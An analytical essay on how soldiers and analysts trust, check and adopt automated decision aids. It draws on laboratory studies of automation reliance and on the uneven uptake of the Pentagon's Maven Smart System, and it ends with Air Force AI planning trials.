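Whether it is sensible to ignore an alert depends on the stakes and on how much is lost by checking. Schuler sets out a rule from Yang (2024) for cases where a check would show whether an alert is true. Let *s* be the share of alerts that are true, *k* the loss from making a check, *M* the loss from ignoring a real target and *W* the loss from acting on a false one, with *M* and *W* each measured against the right decision. Ignoring alerts is better than checking them only if *s* × *M* is less than *k*,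 and acting on them unchecked is better than checking only if (1 − *s*) × *W* is less than *k*.

In the launcher example, suppose the burden of a check is 1, the harm from ignoring a launcher is 20 and the harm from striking the wrong vehicle is 100. If 15 per cent of alerts are true, *s* × *M* is 3, so the crew should check them even though most are false. If 90 per cent are true, (1 − *s*) × *W* is 10, so the crew should still check. Approving alerts unchecked becomes reasonable only when more than 99 per cent are true. But if a check requires sending out a patrol and its burden is 5, ignoring the alerts is the better choice when only 15 per cent are true. A commander who wants the crew to respond will then have to make checks easier or alerts more reliable.

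### The classic experiments

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma did the camouflaged-soldier task from the earlier Army report. At first, the students considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve that trust.

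This finding means that military trainers can use an explanation to keep soldiers from abandoning a good aid after one silly mistake, but an explanation can also lead soldiers to accept a bad aid. The explanation itself does not help users tell which outputs are wrong.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) ran an experiment on combat identification, a more specific military problem. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal to a person ahead, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Bryant (2009) describes the Canadian defence project that produced the experiment in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The report explains that although a reply is informative, the lack of one is ambiguous, because the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado faced a similar ambiguity when their battery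 received no identification signal.

Participants decided whether to shoot at simulated targets. They had no aid, an aid that was 67 per cent reliable or one that was 80 per cent reliable. The aid was always correct when it identified a friend, so it made errors only when it signalled "unknown". The researchers told some participants how often that signal was right and left others to work it out.

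Wang and colleagues judged reliance by comparing how readily participants shot with how readily an ideal decision maker would shoot, given the signal and the payoffs. Participants who knew the aid's reliability came closer to this ideal, while those who didn't know it had difficulty estimating it. Bryant reports that beliefs about reliability were associated with trust, and trust with reliance, but that beliefs and reliance were not closely related. Someone could therefore follow a poor aid after overestimating it, or neglect a good one.

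Two follow-up experiments in the project changed how the device presented its information. In one, making the simulated aid behave more like the real prototypes changed participants' trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. In the other, participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as reliability fell. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when it combined the reliability information with the identification instead of showing them separately.

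Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked how reliable an aid must be to help. They gathered 35 comparisons from 20 studies in which people had done a task both with and without an imperfect aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to its benefit. The benefit fell to zero at about 70 per cent reliability, and below that people did worse on average with the aid than without it. Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation in the benefit.

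A bad aid can do harm even though users are free to ignore it, because some users kept depending on it. In multitasking studies, people also tended to protect their performance on the other task, so the aid's errors hurt the aided task most.

### What later work upheld

The broad relationship between accuracy and use has held up well. Schuler pooled earlier and later studies of people doing two tasks at once and found that the more accurate an aid was, the more often people accepted its output without checking and the less often they checked it. The two behaviours were equally common when about 70 per cent of alerts, or about 60 per cent of silences, were correct. These figures are rough because the data on checking came from only three articles for alerts and two for silences.

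The 70 per cent threshold is not a safe rule for target identification. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that it is an average across widely varying studies and needs more testing before being applied to soldiers identifying vehicles. Rare targets are a further difficulty because experimenters usually make them far more common than they are in the field. In the gauge experiment, half of the trials contained a failure. The first launcher detector is 95 per cent accurate overall, well above the threshold, but 85 per cent of its alerts are false.

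People also still underuse good aids in newer experiments. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared people using a fairly accurate aid with mathematical models of how efficiently they could combine its judgement with their own. Even though the aid estimated its own certainty, people performed almost as badly as the least efficient models predicted, and less efficiently than pairs of humans working together. Laboratory results therefore do not support a general claim that people defer to machines.

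Telling users about an aid's reliability still looks useful, but how the information is presented matters. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave participants detection rates for an aid in a flight simulation and saw no improvement in performance. A user who knows that an aid detects 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles still has to do the calculation above to learn how likely an alert is to be right, and few people do it correctly. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians were right in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and 46 per cent when given counts of patients. A crew would probably understand "90 of these 585 alerts were launchers" more easily than the two rates.

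Later Canadian work found similar results for rifle sights that detect targets automatically. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Justin Hollands, who co-authored the 2009 experiment, said that participants detected targets much better with the aid, whether it tended towards false alarms or misses. When the researchers told participants which error the aid tended to make, their own decisions shifted in the same direction.

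### Maven from 2017 to 2022

Project Maven used a machine-learning aid with a high error rate in real operations. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved the project in April 2017, wanted the software in the field by the end of the year. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, pushed to deploy minimally tested systems in active wars. According to Manson, Cukor argued that this was the only way to improve the AI and build its users' trust and skill.

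The first part of that argument has considerable support, because developers needed data and complaints from real missions. The second part conflicts with the experiments, in which early errors lower trust and later improvements restore it slowly.

The special operators in Somalia who disconnected the first software did what the experiments would predict. In one description in Manson's book, the software "may as well have been in a closet". With help from a Maven contractor, the operators later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

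Political scientist Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, give a similar account in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They put early accuracy at about 50 per cent, with many false detections and particular difficulty telling men, women and children apart. The first teams to try the software, from a naval special warfare group, were unimpressed but saw potential. Clarke's command was a partner in the project and had an interest in its success, so the article's admission of poor accuracy is more credible than its later praise.

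An early press account was much more favourable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. The figures may differ because they describe different versions or places, or because they measure different things. A detector can recognise 80 per cent of the vehicles in a video even if more than half of the boxes it draws are wrong. None of these accounts defines accuracy precisely enough to show why the figures differ.

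Several things changed between the disconnection in Somalia and the wider use that followed. Maven sent software engineers to the field to collect complaints and make changes on the spot. Operators pointed out mistakes bluntly and asked for features such as object tracking and alerts about activity just off screen. The first algorithms had fitted badly into the military's existing programs, so the team brought in a commercial vendor to build a better interface. General Tony Thomas, Clarke's predecessor, had also directed his units to experiment relentlessly with the technology. Because all of this happened together, we can't tell from this history how much of the recovery came from fewer errors.

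The 2003 experiments suggest how the contractor may have helped. Someone who can explain why the software mistakes a shadow for a person gives operators a reason to keep using it after they see that mistake. Someone sitting with them can also point out correct detections, which a team that has unplugged the system will never see.

By 2022, the relationship between users and software looked very different. The 18th Airborne Corps had begun testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its staff used the system to find possible targets for Ukrainian forces. They called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Each one often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. By May 2022, the corps was passing them on frequently. Kraus reports 70 targets on some days and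 a record of 267 in one day.

These are counts of what the corps sent, so they measure use, not correctness. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. Staff presumably discarded most of them before passing anything on, but the number they missed is not public.

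If the figure is right, frequent false alarms do not always lead to disuse. A wrong box on a screen matters more to a special operator in the middle of a raid than to an analyst at a desk. The analyst may be able to glance at the image and delete the box, and may gladly accept ten bad suggestions to get one launcher that nobody had found. Yang's rule supports the same conclusion, because when alerts are easy to check, they are worth having even if only a small share are true. True detections were also very valuable in a war against an army with many vehicles to find.

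### Accurate aids and errors that nobody notices

As an aid improves, its users have fewer mistakes to learn from. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's (2016) review of automation bias studies, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy was high and steady than when it varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

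The comparison supports a slightly narrower conclusion because the two kinds of aid differed in consistency as well as accuracy, and variation may itself keep people alert. Users develop different habits with an aid that is consistently right 95 per cent of the time than with one that alternates between good and bad weeks. A machine-learning aid that moves between theatres of operation could resemble either.

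More automation bias need not mean more wrong decisions. Suppose an aid makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and its reviewers catch 70, so 30 get through. A better aid makes only 10, and its more trusting reviewers catch 2, so 8 get through. The second group misses a much larger share of the errors but makes fewer wrong decisions. But if snow or a new type of vehicle raises the number of wrong recommendations to 200, and both groups keep catching errors at their old rates, the first group would let 60 through and the second 160. The second group would also be slower to notice the change because it was checking less.

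Machine-learning errors may weaken the lesson further. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. Users can learn only from the errors they notice. If two aids are each wrong in 10 of every 100 outputs, but users notice nine of the first aid's errors and only one of the second's, the first will seem 91 per cent accurate and the second 99 per cent, so users will trust the second more even though both are 90 per cent accurate.

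Both old and new technology can make errors that users notice and errors that they miss. The Patriot system mislabelled the Tornado because of a fixed rule, and the label looked plausible enough for the crew to fire. Many of Maven's early mistakes were visible to anyone watching the video. Users could see the errors in both ALIS and early Maven, so they would be expected to distrust both systems, and they did. If a model mislabelled a civilian lorry as a launcher in a blurred satellite image, the analyst would learn much less distrust from the error because they may never discover it.

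The laboratory studies probably make this learning look easier than it is. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show participants whether they had been right. Schuler also found that people adjusted to an aid using feedback from one trial to the next. Analysts who forward real targets cannot count on such feedback, so these results apply best to aids whose mistakes quickly become obvious.

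If engineers fix the mistakes that operators report, the obvious errors will tend to disappear first, leaving a higher proportion that nobody noticed. Users would then rarely see the aid fail, and their trust could grow faster than its accuracy. Tests with known answers could give them a better estimate of that accuracy than their own experience does. The tests would need repeating when the terrain, the sensors or the enemy's equipment changed, because any of these changes can alter the share of alerts that are true.

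## Why uptake of Maven Smart System is uneven

Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September. That same year, some NATO officers kept using PowerPoint instead, and an American reserve unit preparing to deploy had no immediate access to Maven. Wrong detections probably explain little of this unevenness. How much work the software saves or adds, and whether people are ordered to use it, explain more.

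### The work a tool saves and the work it adds

People tend to keep a tool when it saves them more work than it costs. The costs are learning the tool, feeding it data and correcting its output. Learning comes mostly at the start, while feeding and correcting recur. Suppose a person expects to use the tool *n* times, and each use saves *s* minutes but takes *f* minutes of feeding and *c* minutes of correcting. The tool repays *L* minutes of learning only if:

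*n* × (*s* − *f* − *c*) > *L*

The length of the Army's courses gives an idea of *L*. *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), an article from the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, lists a six-hour course for basic operators and a 40-hour course for people who build tools inside Maven. If Maven saves an operator a net 30 minutes a day, a full-time staff officer recovers the six hours in 12 working days, or just under three weeks. A reservist who trains one weekend a month needs six months. At the same rate, recovering the 40 hours takes the full-time officer about four months and the reservist more than three years, by which time the reservist may have left the job.

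The tool often saves work for someone other than the person who enters the data. A general who can read a live map no longer has to wait for a briefing, but a sergeant in a battalion has to enter the data that keeps the map accurate. The tool can create more work for the sergeant than it saves, even if the headquarters as a whole benefits.

How much time Maven saves an officer also depends on what the commander will accept. If slides for a daily briefing take two hours to prepare, and the commander agrees to look at Maven's map instead, the officer saves most of those two hours. If the commander still wants slides, the officer has to consult Maven and then make the slides anyway.

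The analysts with the strongest reason to keep using a tool may be those who check it least, because checking takes up some of the time the tool saves. Suppose a tool saves an analyst 60 minutes but takes 15 minutes to supply with data and 30 minutes to check properly. An analyst who does the checking gains 15 minutes, while one who skips it gains 45.

### Where Maven has saved work

Much of the time Maven saves comes from bringing data together. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes that estimate. It also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on how staff used to move detections by hand between "about eight or nine systems".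 *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

These are rough estimates from people with a stake in the project, but the problem is real. Analysts in Afghanistan experienced it when they retyped data.

I Corps, an Army headquarters, introduced Maven in six weeks. Two officers involved discussed the rollout on a podcast from War Room, the Army War College's online journal, and one said Maven had halved staff processing time. The podcast's summary credits the organisation's culture, how easily the software fitted existing processes and, perhaps most of all, leadership.

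*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American war in Iraq that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 people.

A hundredfold saving is a strong reason to learn new software, but the corps achieved it in exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco does not define performance or give an error rate. The software gave artillery staff direct access to satellite images, highlighted images for analysts to review, and carried each request through the chain of command. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the saving came from AI detections and how much from ending the manual paperwork.

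The corps also had unusual help from the companies' engineers, who worked beside soldiers during exercises and deployments and taught them the system. The developers released changes every 90 days, timed to match the exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse in certain weather, they could get it fixed quickly, whereas F-35 maintainers sometimes waited months for an answer about a parts record. This support made Maven easier to learn and correct, and a unit that receives only the software will not get the same benefit.

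Even in this favoured unit, some soldiers at first thought AI was useless for artillery, but experience changed their minds. Operators later disabled algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, which Probasco regards as justified scepticism. A count of Maven users would not show this kind of rejection.

Many of the newer uses of Maven have little to do with targets. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* describes an intelligence battalion that has used Maven since October 2025 to combine its records of personnel, equipment and property. Commanders can quickly see how ready the battalion is to deploy, which matters because the division must be able to leave for anywhere in the world within 18 hours.

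The battalion's chief maintenance officer, Warrant Officer Charles Davis, built the tools without being ordered to. Davis had not used such systems before 2025 and recalled that "no one told me I couldn't". He did most of the learning, and the rest of the battalion shared the time saved. If ten people each save half an hour a day, they recoup a builder's 40 hours of training in eight working days. The brigade above the battalion has also begun to use the tools.

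Tools that soldiers build themselves carry the risk that the Army will withdraw them. It briefly took down another soldier's program, which offered data on past promotions, for a compliance review.

Logistics is another growing use. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reports that the command, which moves American troops and supplies around the world, had begun using Maven to follow events in the areas it serves. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, also lists supply chains, readiness, budgeting, and modelling and simulation as uses. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks.

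Growth in these uses raises uptake but not reliance on AI for targeting. Mistakes in a battalion's own records are also easier to spot, since the people who use the records can often check them by counting the vehicles in the motor pool.

Maven can also take a lot of preparation. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) describes its use by V Corps, an Army headquarters, in an exercise simulating the defence of NATO's eastern flank. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an operations research officer there, said that AI tools need defined inputs, instructions and data libraries that reflect how the unit really works. Without them, he said, the outputs may be "inconsistent or not actionable". Soldiers who get such outputs might blame the software, as battalion analysts blamed DCGS-A for delays partly caused by their own choice of method.

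The corps mapped its AI projects and found "pockets of innovation" in an aviation brigade, a cavalry regiment and an artillery brigade. Wilson wanted to coordinate them better to reduce duplication. Two brigades under the same general can therefore have very different experiences of Maven because only one has someone like Davis.

Staff may have to repeat some of their learning when Maven's language model changes. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language-model features, but that in 2026, after a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Staff who have built tools around one model would need to retest them with another.

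### What orders change

People who are ordered to use a tool will open it even if it saves them no time or effort, because refusing an order has consequences. But superiors can enforce an order only where they can see whether it is being followed. A commander can see that a report arrived through the system, but can less easily see that its author first worked everything out in a private spreadsheet, much as F-35 squadrons kept parallel records alongside ALIS. If the official tool saves little work, an order to use it can raise log-in figures while staff do the job twice.

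Commanders still have good reason to require a tool's use when it depends on everyone's data. Suppose ten battalions report their status to a brigade in a conference call every evening. If only nine also enter it in Maven, the brigade may keep the call, and those nine then report twice. Once the tenth joins, the brigade can cancel the call, which benefits everyone. No single battalion can make the others use Maven, but the brigade commander can. Battalions may, however, fill in the fields carelessly just to comply, leaving someone else to correct them.

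In a memo dated 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Harper gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. The memo also gave Stanley's office oversight of the system. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform.

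The memo, as CSIS and Harper describe it, is addressed to the people who fund and manage Maven, so it does not directly oblige staff officers to use the software. It can still affect whether they do, because permanent funding increases the number of times they can expect to use what they learn, which is *n* in the formula. In 2024, according to Probasco, the version used by the 18th Airborne Corps had no guaranteed long-term funding, so a unit could have spent weeks learning software that later disappeared.

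The Marine Corps went further. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reports that from 7 July 2026 all Marine units had to report their operations, activities and investments through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), which runs inside Maven and is unrelated to the F-35 system with the same acronym. Marines enter structured data instead of writing narrative reports, and AI tools combine the entries on a dashboard. Commanders had to activate their own Maven licences and make sure key staff did the same.

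Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, a senior officer at Marine headquarters, presented ODIN as a way to reduce administrative work. It should spare headquarters from compiling documents, but the Marine who files a report benefits only if filling in a form is quicker than writing a few paragraphs. A form also leaves less room for anything its designers did not expect.

Elsewhere the pressure came from individual commanders. General Randall Reed pushed Transportation Command to adopt Maven, according to Defense Daily. The Kentucky National Guard says its 138th Field Artillery Brigade worked with Maven daily "under the directive of CENTCOM", the American command for the Middle East, while deployed there.

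These orders are about opening Maven, entering data in it and making it part of a routine. None of the accounts mentions an order to accept its detections.

### Refusal, missing access and late training

The clearest report of officers refusing to use Maven comes from NATO. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (November 2026), Colonel Arnel David, the American director of NATO's Task Force Maven, said that generals and admirals already supported the system. He said the obstacle was the "frozen middle", officers of about his own rank whose attitude he summed up as "I'm just gonna stick with the PowerPoint". Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, can use Maven, so a missing licence does not explain why officers there don't use it.

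David did not say how many officers he meant or what they disliked, but his admission is easier to believe because he was promoting the system. The explanation is less certain. Middle-ranking officers prepare much of what generals read, so if a general praises Maven but still expects slides, a colonel has a practical reason to stick with PowerPoint. Senior officers could test whether this is the reason by refusing slides for a month.

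The system was also new. NATO (2026) dates its full technical operational capability to 22 June 2026, five months before David's complaint. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reported that summer that NATO's version had more than 10,000 users and that David's team had eight people, or more than 1,250 users per member. David expected the team to double, but even then it would be too small to sit beside its users as the engineers did in the 18th Airborne Corps.

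Training may be part of the problem too. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, Stenson (2026) reports that the US Army's staff college planned to add Maven to its core course for mid-career officers. Most of today's colonels took such courses years ago, before anyone could have taught them Maven.

In March 2026, when Maven already had tens of thousands of users, the Army was still developing a standard course for operators. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said the system was "being fielded so fast" that instructors had to deliver training as quickly as possible. In August 2026, another Army official, Paul Reese, said his colleagues were "rapidly trying to build classes", which he wanted soldiers to take before they received the new command systems (AFCEA, *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization*, 2026). Some users were trained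 earlier, including dozens of Marine units that received both access and training in an August 2025 rollout.

The reserve unit that lacked access was the 166th Regional Support Group in Puerto Rico. Its commander, Colonel Laura Miller, said it had no immediate access to Maven and needed accelerated training before it deployed. In the first week of June 2026, instructors trained 12 of its soldiers, finishing the day before an exercise began. The instructors also copied the Maven displays of the unit that the 166th was about to replace. The 166th had not known it could train on those displays. A usage report in May would have counted its soldiers as non-users, the same way it would count an officer who preferred slides.

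A Maven account does not guarantee access to data. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit of the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its command systems, found that overly restrictive classification significantly hindered data sharing. An analyst who opens Maven and finds much of the relevant data missing may reasonably go back to using the telephone.

People can also avoid a tool because they are wary of using it without knowing what the rules allow. GenAI.mil, a separate product from Maven, is an example. The Pentagon launched this site for commercial language models in December 2025, and a week later some troops told DefenseScoop that they hesitated to use it because they had so little training or guidance. Clear instructions might be enough to change their minds.

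| Reason for not using Maven | Example | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for another method | NATO officers who stay with PowerPoint | Commanders who stop accepting slides |
| No account | The 166th before its deployment | A licence |
| Little or no training | Soldiers who receive Maven before a course exists | Time for courses, and instructors nearby |
| Missing or badly prepared data | V Corps staff without suitable data libraries | Preparation, and looser rules on sharing |

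These causes need different remedies, and confusing them can make resistance look much greater than it is. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 staff, 400 of them have accounts, and 250 of those have been trained. If 200 of the trained staff use Maven every week, uptake is 80 per cent among those able to use it but 20 per cent across the headquarters, which could be mistaken for widespread rejection.

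### What the user counts show

The published figures do not allow that calculation for Maven, because they rarely include the number of people who could have used it. They do show rapid growth. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and cites Palantir's claim that the number had doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users would become about 50,000 in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 by September.

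Mazol gave the September figure only as over 100,000, and linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The war may have brought in many users: Maven gained about 30,000 in the eight months before January and at least 50,000 in the eight months after. Percentage growth seems to have been no faster in the second period, but the figures are too rough to be sure.

It is also unclear whether Mazol counted everyone with an account as "using" the system, or only people who had logged in recently. The Marine Corps has published a more useful number. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026. That is around 3 per cent of the service's roughly 170,000 active-duty members.

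The low share is weak evidence that Marines refused to use Maven, because at the time the service's licence covered only certain commands and one secret network. Some of the 5,500 may have logged in only to file the reports that had become compulsory in July, and the count does not separate them from Marines who chose to use Maven.

On 1 October a new licence opened Maven to every Marine command, including the reserves, on all the networks Marines may use. By Terrill's accounts, the duty to report through Maven had begun 12 weeks earlier. Under the July order, units were to receive instructions for access, but it is not clear how units outside the earlier licence complied. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that each command must name someone to lead the introduction of Maven, and that an updated implementation plan will follow separately.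 The number of accounts will probably jump, whether or not Marines change how they work.

Nearly all these numbers come from people promoting the tool. Stanley's office oversees Maven, Palantir sells it, and Mazol argued for money to build secure data centres at the same conference where he gave his figures. Their counts may well be accurate. But none of these sources reports how many people tried Maven and gave it up, or how often users override its detections, so the growth is good evidence only that access and use have spread.

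Independent evidence is scarce. Probasco cites a 2022 report in which the Pentagon's inspector general praised how Maven's managers monitored their contracts, but that doesn't show whether soldiers found the software useful. The inspector general's newer *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* might be more relevant, but the office listed it in February 2026 as classified, with no redacted version. The evaluation contains one recommendation, which remains open.

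Operational testers could fill the gap. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that surveys are often the only way to evaluate a system's usability and the workload and frustration it causes. The report has an entry for the Command Post Computing Environment, the older Army software that the 166th was leaving behind, but none for Maven among its department-wide or Army programs. The report covers a year that ended before Feinberg's memo, and Maven's new status may bring it more formal testing.

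Defense Daily's *DoD IG Says Army Didn’t Set Minimum ‘User Acceptance’ Levels For IVAS* describes an audit of an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. Before the money was spent, the inspector general warned that the Army might waste up to $22 billion because it had not defined how much acceptance from soldiers would be enough. A minimum acceptance level for Maven would need to count voluntary use separately from compulsory reporting.

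## How hard an aid's output is to check

An officer who uses Maven every day still has to decide how much of its output to check. F-35 maintainers could check many of ALIS's grounding alerts by inspecting the aircraft, but an analyst shown a recommended target on a map can't go and look at it. A planner may not learn whether a machine-generated plan was sound until crews carry it out.

### A part, a target and a plan

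A mechanic checks a parts record against the part itself. If the part is easy to reach, reading its serial number and looking for damage might take ten minutes. This shows whether the record describes the right part and whether the part is visibly worn, but not how many hours it has flown. The mechanic has to look for that figure in other files.

A target recommendation is harder to check. Suppose an aid recommends a building as an enemy headquarters because of a satellite image, a radio signal and two informants' reports. A reviewer would need to see the original image and its date, the margin of error on the signal's location, and any sign that civilians use the building. They would also need to know whether the two reports are independent, because a merged map can display them separately even if both came from the same person. Opening the image takes a minute, tracing the reports could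 take hours, and learning who is inside might require days of watching from a drone. A reviewer who has only a few minutes will probably look at the image, but the error may be in the other evidence.

A plan to attack a building might combine a bomber, escorts, a tanker and a jamming aircraft. A planner with the right data can check fuel, range and timing in perhaps half an hour, but nobody can look up how the enemy will respond. Even the result is weak evidence of the plan's quality, since a good plan can fail through bad luck and nobody carries out the alternatives.

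Limiting what an aid does can make its output easier to check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, argued in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that operators using narrow applications still have a fairly good intuition for what the results should look like.

### When a check is worth making

Yang's rule for alerts assumed that a check would reveal the truth, but many checks miss errors. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *W* the harm from acting on the wrong output and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays if:

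*e* × *d* × *W* > *k*

Suppose that a check takes ten minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and that an error does 20 times as much harm as losing those ten minutes.

| | Aid that is right 70% of the time | Aid that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm that one check prevents | 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 | 0.01 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.16 |
| Is the check worth making? | Yes | No |
| Harm at which checking breaks even | About 4 | 125 |
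| Average checking time per error caught | About 42 minutes | Almost 21 hours |

If a wrong output would instead do 1,000 times as much harm as the delay from checking it, as a strike on the wrong building easily could, each check of the more accurate aid prevents on average 8 times as much harm as the delay causes. The reviewer should therefore check every output. But someone who checks 100 outputs has about a 45 per cent chance of catching no errors, so the work feels pointless. The delay is obvious every time, because other work is waiting.

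Reviewers also tend to check too little when someone else bears the harm. If a reviewer feels only 5 per cent of it, through blame or conscience, the expected benefit to that reviewer falls from 8 to 0.4. That is less than the time and effort of checking, so the reviewer has good reason to skip the check even though everyone else is worse off. A commander can encourage checking by setting aside time for it, so that reviewers lose nothing by doing it, or by rewarding people who catch planted errors. Punishing reviewers after a disaster is less effective if most errors never come to light.

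The rule leaves out the harm a check does when it rejects a good output. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the correct outputs from the 99 per cent aid. On average, the reviewer discards about two good outputs in every 100 and catches 0.8 bad ones. The check may still be worthwhile if bad outputs are very harmful, but human intervention does not always make a system safer. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

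### Too little effort and too little weight

People adjust their effort to an aid's confidence, but they can still use its answer badly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with an online fact-checking task. In the first stage, 1,501 American participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for every correct classification, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize.

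The researchers had calibrated the AI's estimates so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements it rated 80 per cent likely to be true were true. They told participants this and checked that they understood it.

Participants classified 73.5 per cent of the statements correctly, compared with the 73.3 per cent they would have achieved by copying the AI. Their own research helped when the AI gave a statement a 50 per cent chance of being true, as they were right 62 per cent of the time in those cases. But when the AI's estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they gave it too little weight and would have done better by following it.

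They also spent about 40 per cent less time on statements the AI rated certain to be true than on those it rated 50 per cent likely to be true. This is reasonable under the checking rule, because a calibrated AI is less likely to be wrong when it is confident. The participants' mistake was in how they combined the AI's estimate with their own findings.

Participants can check less when the AI is confident and still overrule it, because deciding how hard to look is separate from deciding how much to trust what one finds. Suppose the AI rates a statement 90 per cent likely to be true, so a participant only glances at a web page and gets the impression that the statement is false. If such quick impressions are right 60 per cent of the time, the statement is still about 86 per cent likely to be true. But an overconfident participant who believes these impressions are right 95 per cent of the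 time would put the chance at only about 32 per cent and answer "false".

Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of overconfidence explained almost all of the underweighting. Participants weighted the AI's predictions roughly correctly but gave far too much weight to their own information. When they called a statement definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time. The reduced effort lowered the quality of what they found comparatively little.

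A second stage, with new participants, compared ways of dividing the work. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest with its estimates in view. That policy is a poor model for targeting, because it maximises the number of correct answers and so treats all errors as equally bad. It also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, and a detector can lose that calibration on new terrain. The warning that reviewers can spend less time on a confident recommendation and still reject it for a bad reason probably does apply to targeting. Telling reviewers to trust the AI less would not fix this problem.

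### The Air Force's planning trials

Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams write or adapt tools during each trial, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in a fight, try them in simulated combat. Each 2025 trial covered one planning step. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, joined the steps.

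| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identify possible actions, such as striking or resupplying a unit | Seven times as fast with AI | Similar for machines and people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Similar overall; about 70% of one tool's output was valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate full courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and valid, against 48% of people's |
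| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 5 or 6 taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figures in the official account |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action | No figures in the official account | No figures in the official account |

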